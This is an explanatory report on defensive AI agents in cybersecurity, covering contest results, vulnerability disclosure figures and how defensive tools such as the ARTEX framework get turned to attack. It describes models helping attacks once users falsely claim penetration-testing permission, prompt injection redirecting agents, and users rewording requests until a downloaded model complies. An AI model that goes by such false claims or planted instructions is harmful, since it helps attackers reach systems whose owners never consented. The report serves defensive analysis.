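# Defensive AI Agents in Cybersecurity: Controlled Deployment and the Risk of Autonomous Adaptive Malware

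## What are defensive AI agents, and what is autonomous adaptive malware?

Defensive AI agents are software systems that security teams use to find flaws in computer networks, investigate alerts and respond to intrusions, and that choose their own steps as they work. Autonomous adaptive malware is malicious software that similarly chooses its own actions while running and changes them in response to what it encounters, without an operator directing each step. Automated defence and self-spreading malware both existed long before modern AI, but the software's ability to make choices is newer in both cases.

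Security teams are now giving AI agents real tools and permissions, and governments and researchers worry that the same abilities could be used in attacks. Public discussion often uses "AI malware" and "autonomous attack" loosely, so the labels can cover a worm from 2017, a criminal consulting a chatbot and a program that plans its own intrusion. These differ in ways that affect how a defender can stop them.

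### Agents and playbooks

Most AI agents today run on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. On its own, a model takes in text and produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation and proposes an action, a software tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the goal has been met or something else stops it.

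*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and counterpart cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agentic AI system: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a way of planning. In security work, the tools might include a search over network logs or a console for disabling accounts. Memory holds what the agent has already seen and tried. The agent also needs permissions, which determine what its tools can access or change. Its goal can be quite loose, such as the agencies' example, "minimise downtime for this server". The agent then has to decide whether to restart the machine, block some traffic or do nothing. Some agents also start further agents to handle parts of a task.

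Security teams automated responses well before AI agents, and many use platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), these platforms apply playbooks, which set out in advance the actions to take when a particular event occurs. Typical actions are quarantining a machine, blocking network traffic and revoking a credential (a password or key that grants access). A playbook works quickly, but a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident, isolate the user or system and disrupt a service. Neither speed nor the power to cause damage therefore distinguishes an agent from a playbook.

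*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes traditional automation, which executes actions that people have already approved, from an agent, which evaluates the context and chooses among several permitted responses. Suppose an employee's account logs in from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning and begins downloading files. An automated playbook for that event might disable the account every time. An agent could first check whether the employee is travelling and whether the same laptop has shown other odd behaviour, then choose one of the responses people had approved, such as disabling the account, requiring a fresh login or letting the download continue.

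Yazdinejad and colleagues also require the system to act without a person authorising each response in real time. By that definition, a system that spends an hour investigating an alert and then asks permission to isolate a machine is not agentic defence. This seems too narrow for general use, since such a system still chooses every step of its investigation, and the intelligence agencies' description would include it. How much authority to give it is a separate question. The stricter definition explains why Yazdinejad and colleagues could describe fully agentic defence in July 2026 as largely conceptual or at an early stage, even though playbooks were common and some systems could already adapt their responses within tight constraints.

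### NATO's design for a defensive agent

The idea of defensive agents is older than the language models that now power most of them. In September 2016, a NATO research group began work on software that could defend military computers largely by itself. It published a first design in March 2018, *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Mancini and colleagues, 2018). A reference architecture is a template that specifies the parts a system needs and how they connect. The group wanted one so that agents built by different NATO countries could work together.

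The group narrowed its problem to a single military vehicle with known or suspected malware on one of its computers. An enemy may be jamming the vehicle's radio, so that analysts at a distant headquarters can't help, and the crew lacks the skill and time to hunt for malware. An agent on board therefore has to do most of the work alone. The design gives it five functions.

The agent first senses its environment by gathering data about the vehicle's systems and itself, then compares the current state with patterns it has learned to detect signs of an anomaly or risk. If it finds one, it moves to planning. It searches its repertoire of responses for actions that would resolve the problem, and a selector checks the proposals against the agent's goals and technical constraints, removes what does not fit and adds precautions. In the action stage, the agent carries out the resulting plan and monitors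 whether each step was completed and had the desired effect. If not, it should adjust the plan. When the agent cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion alone, collaboration lets it exchange information with other agents or a command centre and negotiate a joint response.

The fifth function, learning, uses the agent's record of its own experience to improve the other four. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, a companion paper from the same group, represent that experience as a series of episodes, each a sequence of actions and observations followed by a reward:

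E = ({a₁, e₁}, {a₂, e₂}, …; R)

Here each *a* is an action, each *e* is what the agent perceived afterwards, and *R* is a number for how well the episode went. In the paper's example, the agent checks the file system and finds an unexpected file. It deletes the file and sees that it is gone. It then takes no action but still observes traffic to the enemy's command server. The reward is close to zero because the intrusion continued even though the deletion worked. An agent that scored itself only on completed steps would have wrongly counted the episode as a success.

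Kott, Mancini and colleagues also describe an attack. Malware gets into the vehicle's management system during maintenance, and the agents may well miss it. The malware then probes for the battle management system, which shows the crew where friendly and enemy forces are. The agents detect the probing, put the battle management system on alert and lower their trust in the computer where the probing began. They try to block the attack, detect that the countermeasure has failed, restart the battle management system to return it to a safe state, and isolate the infected computer. In a more severe version, the restart is impossible. The agents at first leave a suspicious connection open because the mission depends on the system at the other end. Later they assess which components the vehicle can do without, take those offline and tell the commander what to operate by hand.

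A playbook could contain any one of those steps, but it takes an agent to choose between them based on what has already failed and what the crew still needs. The distinction between playbooks and agents is not perfectly clear, though. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes the agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher", but accepts that when time is short it may have to fall back on simple condition-action rules, which are very like a playbook.

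All of this was only a design. Theron and colleagues called it preliminary and said its ability to fight malware still had to be evaluated. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, wrote that an agent able to cope with a real battlefield was beyond the AI of the time. Fighting malware often means deleting or quarantining software, and Kott, Mancini and colleagues conceded that nobody could guarantee a friendly computer would still work afterward. They limited destructive actions to the computer the agent runs on, subject to rules of engagement, and provided for a human controller to observe, direct and modify the agent whenever communications allowed.

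### Malware, worms and exploits

Malware, under one definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is software or firmware whose purpose is to run an unauthorised process that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. The definition is based on purpose and permission and specifies no technique, so it covers crude programs as well as clever ones.

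A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a system, and an exploit is the means of misusing it. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, so exploits written for it stop working. Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A penetration tester may use the same exploits as a criminal, but has the owner's consent.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a worm as malware that spreads across a network by copying itself from one machine to another. IEEE's *Worm* explains that a worm is a complete program that needs neither a host file nor a user's click to start spreading. A virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file to spread, though people often use "virus" for worms as well.

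Copying is not malicious in itself. The NATO design allowed the defensive agent to move or copy itself to another computer, but only within a friendly network and under exceptional, well-specified conditions. Kott, Mancini and colleagues insisted that this did not make the agent a virus, but they did not want to "derail" their work by debating such a controversial topic.

### Autonomy, adaptation and self-replication

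A program can be autonomous, adaptive or self-replicating without being the other two, though people conflate these properties when they talk about AI-driven malware. An autonomous program runs without an operator directing each step. An adaptive program changes its method to suit the target or after a failure. A self-replicating program makes working copies of itself on other machines.

| Case | Autonomy | Adaptation | Self-replication |
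|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person attacking with an AI's help | No | Yes | No |
| Malware that has a model rewrite its code | Often | Only if the method changes too | Depends on the program |

WannaCry was ransomware that encrypted a victim's files and demanded payment, on average $300 in bitcoin, which doubled after three days. It was also a worm, so it could spread from machine to machine without an operator steering it. On the morning of 12 May 2017, a security researcher discovered the version that made it famous, which spread within hours. US-CERT's *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, cited reports of tens of thousands of infections in as many as 74 countries.

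But WannaCry had only one way of spreading. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, identifies it as EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit in April. Microsoft had already released a patch, and *Cyber Alert* (2017), from MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among US state and local governments, stated that patched machines were not vulnerable to EternalBlue. WannaCry could not devise another way into those machines. It still did enormous damage, which shows that malware can be dangerous without being intelligent.

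Suppose a person breaks into a company with an AI system's help. The person picks the target, describes the network, reads the model's suggestions and decides what to try next. This attack can be highly adaptive, since both the person and the model respond to what they find. It is not autonomous, because the person directs the steps, and nothing copies itself. If the person hands over more of the steps and checks in only occasionally, the attack gradually becomes more autonomous, but there is no natural point at which it starts to count as autonomous.

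Malware is adaptive in the sense that matters here only when something it encounters, such as a blocked route or a different operating system, leads it to attack differently. Malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code is the type most likely to be mistaken for adaptive malware, but the use of a model does not establish that it adapts in this way. Security tools recognise known malware partly by its code, so a rewritten copy may go undetected, which can be a serious problem for defenders. Yet the copy may still exploit the same flaw in the same way, in which case a patch stops it, as a patch stopped WannaCry.

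Malware can also be more or less adaptive. The malware in NATO's vehicle scenario carries several exploits and uses one that matches a flaw it finds on its target. It is more flexible than WannaCry, but it is limited to the exploits it carries. With an agent that composes a new plan for each target, like Guan and colleagues' 2026 laboratory worm, defenders have no fixed list of attacks to address one by one.

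Not everybody uses "autonomy" in the thin sense above. For Theron and colleagues, an autonomous agent has a decision-making capacity of its own. WannaCry hardly meets that standard, because it ran unattended but had very little to decide. The thin sense is still more useful for sorting attacks, because it separates the question of whether malware needs an operator from the question of whether it depends on one flaw. Defenders may be able to stop malware that needs an operator by cutting the operator's connection, and they can stop malware that depends on one flaw by fixing the flaw. Neither remedy works against malware that is both autonomous and adaptive, and if it also replicates, defenders have to find and remove every copy.

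NATO's researchers expected to face something of this kind. Their 2018 papers already call enemy malware "software cyber agents", and Theron and colleagues warned that effective defence might become impossible without defensive agents if attackers also turned to systems of many cooperating agents. The phrase "autonomous intelligent malware" comes from Théron and Kott (2019). *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* contrasts it with cheap, generic malware that spreads widely and hits whatever is easy to reach, as ransomware had been doing. The intelligent kind would identify its own targets, look for pathways to them, and devise and execute attacks. This description includes autonomy and adaptation but not self-replication, and spreading could work against malware meant to stay hidden inside one weapon system.

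Théron and Kott thought the defensive agent had to learn because enemy malware would keep changing, and had to hide because enemy malware would try to find and destroy it. They defined the agents on both sides as software or hardware that makes smart decisions on its own about its course of action in uncertain and adverse environments. They presented the malicious version as an assumption about future wars and gave no example of one. They thought defensive agents would not be ready for daily military use for another 10 to 15 years.

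## What do defensive agents do today, and how well?

Security teams use AI agents to find and patch software flaws, sort and investigate alerts, and contain intrusions. Performance is easiest to measure for software flaws, because researchers can plant flaws in a program and count how many an agent finds. It is harder to measure for an agent that guards a live network, since nobody can be sure which intrusions it missed.

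### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Teams entered "cyber reasoning systems", programs that had to find flaws, patch them and exploit them in rivals' systems without human help. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) traces today's agents back to these programs, which relied on techniques such as fuzzing, in which software is fed huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash.

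The systems did well in the contest, but they could handle only preset file formats and types of flaw, and their methods did not carry over to ordinary software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the team that won DARPA's next contest, describes the 2016 event as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture".

That next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest using the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Each system worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 projects, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the scored projects, most of them written by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training.

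The tasks imitated a developer's routine. A system might have to scan a whole new release, check a recent code change or judge a warning from another tool. Systems earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw, and they lost points for wrong answers. Patches earned more on the reasoning that a fix saves a developer more time than a report does.

Most of the finalists searched for flaws in two ways at once. They ran fuzzers in parallel, often with a language model suggesting starting inputs. They also had a model read the code, mark places that looked dangerous and discard the least plausible. An agent then tried to construct an input that would trigger the suspected flaw. A crash proved that the flaw was real. The fuzzers could still build on inputs that didn't cause one.

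To write a patch, an agent studied the crash, changed the code and rebuilt the program. It then checked that the crash no longer occurred and, in nearly every system, that the project's tests still passed. If a check failed, it tried again. In ordinary use, the people who maintain an open-source project would still decide whether a finding matters and whether to accept the patch.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They therefore patched about 80% of the flaws they found. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task. A year earlier, in the semifinal, the systems found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. The final's totals pool seven systems, so an organisation that ran only one should expect less.

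To see how much of this came from AI, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing found 34 of them. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs have to satisfy more complicated rules. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed. In 15 of those cases, the system was checking a recent change, which indicated roughly where the flaw was.

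The contest's final scores are a poor measure of technical skill. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how stable their systems were. Two strong systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A company that installs an agent on its own messy systems should expect similar trouble.

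### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The contest also showed that automatic checks can pass incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two more agents: Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 to be wrong.

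Some of these patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by capping how many times an endless loop could run. Others removed the flaw but changed what the program did. One changed how an archive-unpacking tool handled links between files, which the project's tests did not cover. A few introduced new bugs.

The better finalists did more checking. Several tried each patch against many crashing inputs or fuzzed the patched program again, but the two highest scorers still had error rates of about 16% and 21%. This work all used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But however strong the model is, a project's tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a person who understands the program still has to read a patch before relying on it.

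### The frontier models of 2026

Language models have improved very quickly at this work since the contest. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

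Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 150 of Firefox, a browser that hundreds of millions of people have used. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla's assessment that an elite human researcher could have found any of these flaws, so the model's advantage was how many it found and how quickly.

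SecurityWeek suggested that many of the 271 flaws were minor, because only three of the entries that Mozilla published in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws, credited Claude. Some probably were minor, but the three entries are weak evidence that few of the flaws mattered. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that companies need not file an entry for a flaw they discover themselves, and that Mozilla used to group many such flaws under one entry.

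In November 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). The count is OpenAI's own. After the earlier batch, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, had argued that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. That may be right for code that stays the same, but browsers change constantly, and a newer model may find flaws that an older one missed.

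### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mozilla could fix the flaws in its own browser, but much more goes wrong when the people who find a flaw are not the ones who fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source projects and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers.

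In the standard procedure, a model produces a candidate flaw, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report, and the project's maintainers then have to design and release a fix. Anthropic also sends some reports straight to maintainers without the independent check, including to projects that ask for them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count:

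| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws had been patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed the figures for May, when 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had been patched, or about one in 16. The patched share doubled in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, and patches take time, so the patched share may keep rising.

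VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker account. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, the itemised list behind the totals. Only 15 of those had been marked fixed in the previous two months. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed.

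Anthropic counts 629 fixed flaws and VulnCheck counts 217 because they use different criteria. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the figures, explains that Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. VulnCheck includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's number is the better estimate of how many flaws people have repaired. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the share of flaws fixed look too low because most of those candidates never reached a maintainer.

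Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise is stronger evidence of repetitive output and late sorting than of outsiders finding the same flaws. VulnCheck interprets it instead as a sign that other people were finding those flaws while reports sat in a queue.

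VulnCheck has a stronger case on the burden for maintainers. Anthropic's stated accuracy of 94.2% applies only to the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and it counts as accurate any real flaw, even one that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers will not fix. The results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 made public, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. One project cannot establish a general error rate, but a maintainer who has to work through reports like these may reasonably doubt that they help.

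Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that bad reports do so much damage because a language model can easily produce a plausible but wrong report, while a maintainer needs time and skill to show that it is wrong. Outside review takes that work off the maintainer, but human reviewers also have limited time. By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate bugs and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then opened a service through which projects can request a scan.

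The shortage of fixes is not inevitable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's own count of repairs to its own systems, where it controls both the code and the staff. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller scanning service, checks every finding before a maintainer sees it and says that 80% of the 120 flaws it reported now have fixes. Both figures are self-reported, and some of Anthropic's "issues" may be trivial. Still, together with the Firefox case, they suggest that an agent's findings are most useful where somebody has the time and authority to act on them. The open-source figures also leave out whatever Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have quietly patched in their own products, so they understate the project's total effect by an unknown amount.

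### Sorting and investigating alerts

A security team's monitoring tools can raise far more alerts than its analysts can examine, and most organisations would like software to clear the harmless ones. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional monitoring, which compares events with fixed rules and thresholds. An agent can take an alert, retrieve the relevant logs, check connected users and machines, and compare what it finds with earlier events. It can then close the alert, gather more evidence or pass the case to an analyst.

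When an employee reports a suspicious email, a defensive agent might check the sender and the links, find out who else received the message, and look for anyone who entered a password afterwards. An analyst would then get a case with the evidence assembled. In March 2025 Microsoft introduced agents that sort phishing reports, investigate possible data leaks and manage identities. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*, Microsoft presents them as a way to free analysts for more complex threats. CrowdStrike, another security company, also keeps people in charge of critical decisions.

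These accounts explain what the products are for. To judge a product, a security manager would also need to know how much time it saves and how often it closes an alert about a real intrusion. An agent that clears 95% of the queue could still fail badly if it closes the alert about the only real attack that month.

The AI Cyber Challenge tested a related skill, telling real warnings from false ones. Its organisers sent the finalists 13 warnings of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, eight real and five false. Zhang and colleagues report that one system that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 right and another got 9. A system that accepted every warning would have got 8, so this was a modest improvement on a very small test.

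Other finalists accepted a warning only if they had triggered a matching flaw themselves. Trail of Bits made no mistakes, but it judged only one warning. Team Atlanta judged eight and accepted two that were false. This method could not dismiss a warning, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that the flaw is absent. The same difficulty arises in analyzing live intrusions, where an agent that finds nothing suspicious in the logs may have looked in the wrong place.

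### Containing an intrusion

Once an agent concludes that an intruder is present, it can try to limit the damage, for example by isolating a machine or changing a firewall rule. Like NATO's vehicle agent, it then checks whether the action worked and adjusts its plan if it didn't. A mistake can do immediate harm, because the agent may isolate a machine that a hospital or factory needs.

Most research agents for cyber defense learn by reinforcement learning. The agent plays through a simulated attack over and over and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned high rewards. This slow training happens before the agent faces an intruder, so it can then choose an action almost at once. Dotterrer and colleagues consider these agents very good at rapid tactical decisions, such as choosing a containment action under time pressure.

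But the agent has learned to defend only the networks in its simulator. A real company has different machines and connections, and people who behave unusually for legitimate reasons. Dotterrer and colleagues note that agents trained by reinforcement learning struggle with unfamiliar networks and with decisions that depend on context. Retraining helps only if somebody can build an accurate simulation of the new network and keep it up to date as the network changes.

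A language-model agent starts with broad knowledge of software and networks. It can read a description of a network it has never seen, take account of a note that the finance department is running payroll tonight, and explain its proposal to an analyst in plain words. However, it is slow because it has to generate text at each step, and despite its general knowledge it may still misjudge which machine an organisation can do without.

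Designers could have a language model handle the investigation and a small trained agent make the fastest decisions within limits. Lazer and colleagues review research that favours a similar division of labour, in which each agent handles one stage of defence. A narrow agent is easier to train because it has fewer possible actions.

Dotterrer and colleagues' comparison is qualitative and based on the research literature. It suggests particular strengths and failures to expect, but does not estimate how many intrusions either type would stop. They also judge that technical limits still keep autonomous agents from scaling beyond controlled environments. Companies seem to share some of that caution. Digital Watch reports that organizations in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure remain especially wary of full autonomy because a false alarm could shut down an essential service.

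### What defenders would lose without these agents

Without AI agents, defenders would be substantially worse at finding flaws. Ordinary fuzzing would have missed at least 22 of the planted flaws that the AI Cyber Challenge's finalists found, and Mozilla would have had to find 271 flaws in Firefox some other way. Elite researchers could in principle have found these flaws, but they are few and have other software to examine.

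The loss would also be very uneven. Organisations that can check and repair their own code quickly would lose the most, while a volunteer project with a long queue of unverified reports would lose less and might benefit from receiving fewer of them. The open-source figures suggest that many projects need help with checking and patching more than they need more findings.

It is much less clear how many attacks this work prevents, partly because a patch protects only the people who install it. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws, which it takes as a sign that most were of little use to attackers. Another explanation is that defenders fixed many of the flaws before attackers found them. Telling which is right would require knowing what would have happened to the same flaws if nobody had reported them.

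The evidence on sorting alerts and containing intrusions is too thin to estimate the loss there. Agents can look for flaws in an isolated copy of a program without any power over a working network. An organisation could therefore refuse to let agents disable accounts or isolate machines and still use them to find flaws, which is the benefit researchers have measured best.

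## Why could a defensive agent be turned into malware?

An attacker could misuse a defensive agent in two ways. One is to get a copy of the software and run it against somebody who never agreed to a test. The other is to take over an agent that a company has already installed, along with the permissions it holds there. The worry that either could happen rests on four claims:

1. Finding and testing a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it in order to use it.
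2. A defensive agent already holds access and permissions that an intruder wants.
3. What separates a test from an attack is the owner's authorisation, which an agent often cannot verify.
4. Restrictions that live in a hosted service do not travel with open-source tools or with open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's supervision.

The claim about access matters most when somebody takes over an agent. The other three claims explain how a copied tool could do harm, and attackers have already misused one such tool on a large scale. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, an open-source AI penetration-testing tool, on GitHub. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer intended it for authorised testing within defined scopes, but attackers have used it since at least August.

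### Finding a flaw to fix it and finding it to use it

To show that suspicious code contains a real flaw, an agent usually has to find an input that makes the program misbehave, as the finalists did in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Developers need that input to reproduce the problem and check the fix, but an attacker could use it as a starting point. Penetration testing overlaps even more with attacking, because the tester has to show that a flaw lets an intruder in.

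Lazer and colleagues extend the argument beyond flaws, pointing out that planning, memory and the ability to coordinate tools and other agents help with offence as well as defence. An agent that can keep track of what it has tried during a two-day investigation could also do so during an intrusion of the same length.

The skills needed for attack and defence are far from identical, though. Some crashes only stop a program, and turning one into control of a machine can take a lot more work, if that is possible at all. Defenders also need to write patches that fix a flaw while preserving everything else the program does, a skill attackers can do without. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge found more of the planted flaws than they patched. If both sides need to find flaws but only defenders have to repair them, skill at finding flaws may help attackers more.

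Some defensive tasks also have little offensive use. Lazer and colleagues' survey covers fraud detection and insider-threat monitoring as well as the search for flaws. One system it describes, Argos, uses a language model to write readable rules for spotting anomalies in a series of measurements, and can do little beyond detecting and explaining them. Someone who stole Argos might learn what to avoid doing, but would not gain a means of breaking into a system. The claim that defence and attack rely on the same skills is therefore strong for agents that find and test flaws, but weak for many that sort alerts. Because ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, it is close to the most favourable example for that claim.

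Another objection is that a copied testing tool might make poor malware. Malware often has to hide and spread, whereas a defensive agent normally needs to do neither. A tester with the owner's consent, for example, does not have to avoid detection.

ARTEX has weakened the argument that malware needs to hide. The FBI describes its traffic as noisy enough to trigger alerts, but warns that an attack may succeed before defenders can coordinate a response. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers who use such tools as trading stealth for speed. An intruder who can finish in an afternoon has much less need for stealth. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year still needs to hide, and a tool built for noisy testing may be poorly suited to that.

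Turning a defensive agent into self-spreading malware would mean adding an ability that most defensive agents lack. NATO's design, which provided for both hiding and limited copying, is an exception. Even ARTEX, an attack tool, is not a worm. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) explains that ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server, so there is no copy of it to find on a victim's machine.

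### Access that an intruder would want

A defensive agent needs permission to take actions such as isolating machines and disabling accounts. Intruders often spend much of an attack trying to get permissions like these. Even an agent that can only read logs may hold detailed information about the network, including which accounts matter and where monitoring is weak.

In March 2026, attackers used a trusted security tool to steal credentials from systems where developers had installed it themselves. The tool, Trivy, is a scanner from Aqua Security that developers run inside the automated systems that build their software. Elastic, a security and search company, reports that on 19 March a group called TeamPCP compromised the component that runs Trivy in those systems and inserted code that stole the credentials.

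According to Elastic, the attack exposed 33,000 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, across nearly 7,000 machines. The attackers got in with access tokens that still worked weeks after the original theft. They had also stolen the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a library that connects software to language models, and LiteLLM was attacked five days after Trivy.

The best objection here is that conventional software and people hold valuable access too. Trivy is an ordinary scanner, not an AI agent, and attackers have pursued scanners, backup programs and human administrators for decades. In October 2026 Microsoft reported an attack through ConnectWise, a company whose software helps IT firms manage their clients' systems. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the attackers took over the identities of ConnectWise's applications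 to get into customers' systems. They used ARTEX, but the trusted software that gave them access was conventional.

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. This also works for agents. If an agent only looks for flaws in an isolated copy of a program, an intruder could steal nothing more valuable from it than its list of unfixed flaws.

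Agents make least privilege harder to apply. A playbook that disables accounts needs little more than permission to do that. If an agent's goal is to keep a server running, nobody knows in advance exactly which actions it will choose, so operators are tempted to give it broad permissions in case it needs them. An attacker may also be able to redirect an agent without stealing a credential, by planting instructions in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Conventional scanners have bugs too, but they don't follow instructions written in the log files they read.

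### Permission the agent cannot check

Suppose two people ask an agent to find out whether a weakness in a shop's website would let somebody read its customer records, and only one of them works for the shop. The request, the tools and every step of the work could be identical, but the shop has agreed to only one of the tests, perhaps in a contract that the agent never sees. If the user supplies a contract, the agent can't easily tell whether it is genuine.

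Honest users can also send an agent into systems they have no permission to test. A company may approve a test of its own systems without realising that part of what the agent will reach belongs to a supplier or cloud provider that has not agreed to the test.

The FBI found that the models attackers mostly connected to ARTEX showed no observable guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. This is some evidence that a false claim of permission is enough to get a model to help with an attack, but it could also mean that those models would have helped without any such claim.

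Attackers also lie to network defenders about having permission. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that hostile traffic may carry friendly labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan". The sender writes these labels, so they don't prove that the traffic is authorized. An analyst expecting a scheduled test could still allow the traffic, although the FBI does not report how often this has happened.

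The agent doesn't have to verify authorisation itself. A company that sells automated testing can require customers to prove that they control a website before a test begins, for example by publishing a code on it. It can then block the agent's connections to any address outside the agreed list. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement, so they hold even if someone has misled it about who gave permission. Human penetration testers similarly rely on a signed agreement about what they may attack, and aren't expected to infer consent from how the network looks.

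A list of permitted targets seems to keep hosted services, and agents that a company runs on its own network, from being turned into malware. It gives no protection when the attacker runs the tool, because the attacker then writes the list. The developer of ARTEX could ask users to stay within an authorised scope but could not enforce this.

### Restrictions that stay behind

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse requests, record them, look for patterns across them and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. The copy retains any training to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it or keep rewording a request until it complies, without the developer knowing.

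Open-source tools present a similar problem. A developer can stop publishing and updating a tool but cannot recall the copies that other people already have.

Attackers still depend partly on hosted services. ARTEX comes without a language model, and the FBI lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's models among those that users can connect to it. Both companies can watch for that use and cut it off. The need for a model gives defenders some control that they lack over standalone hacking software, but an attacker who loses access to one model can connect another. The FBI reports that attackers already favour models that are cheap and unguarded.

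Openness also benefits defenders. A hospital that is unwilling to send its network logs to an outside company can use an open-weight model to analyse them on its own machines. Security teams can read the code of an open tool and adapt it to an unusual network. If a developer offers only a hosted service, people who would never misuse the technology lose these options.

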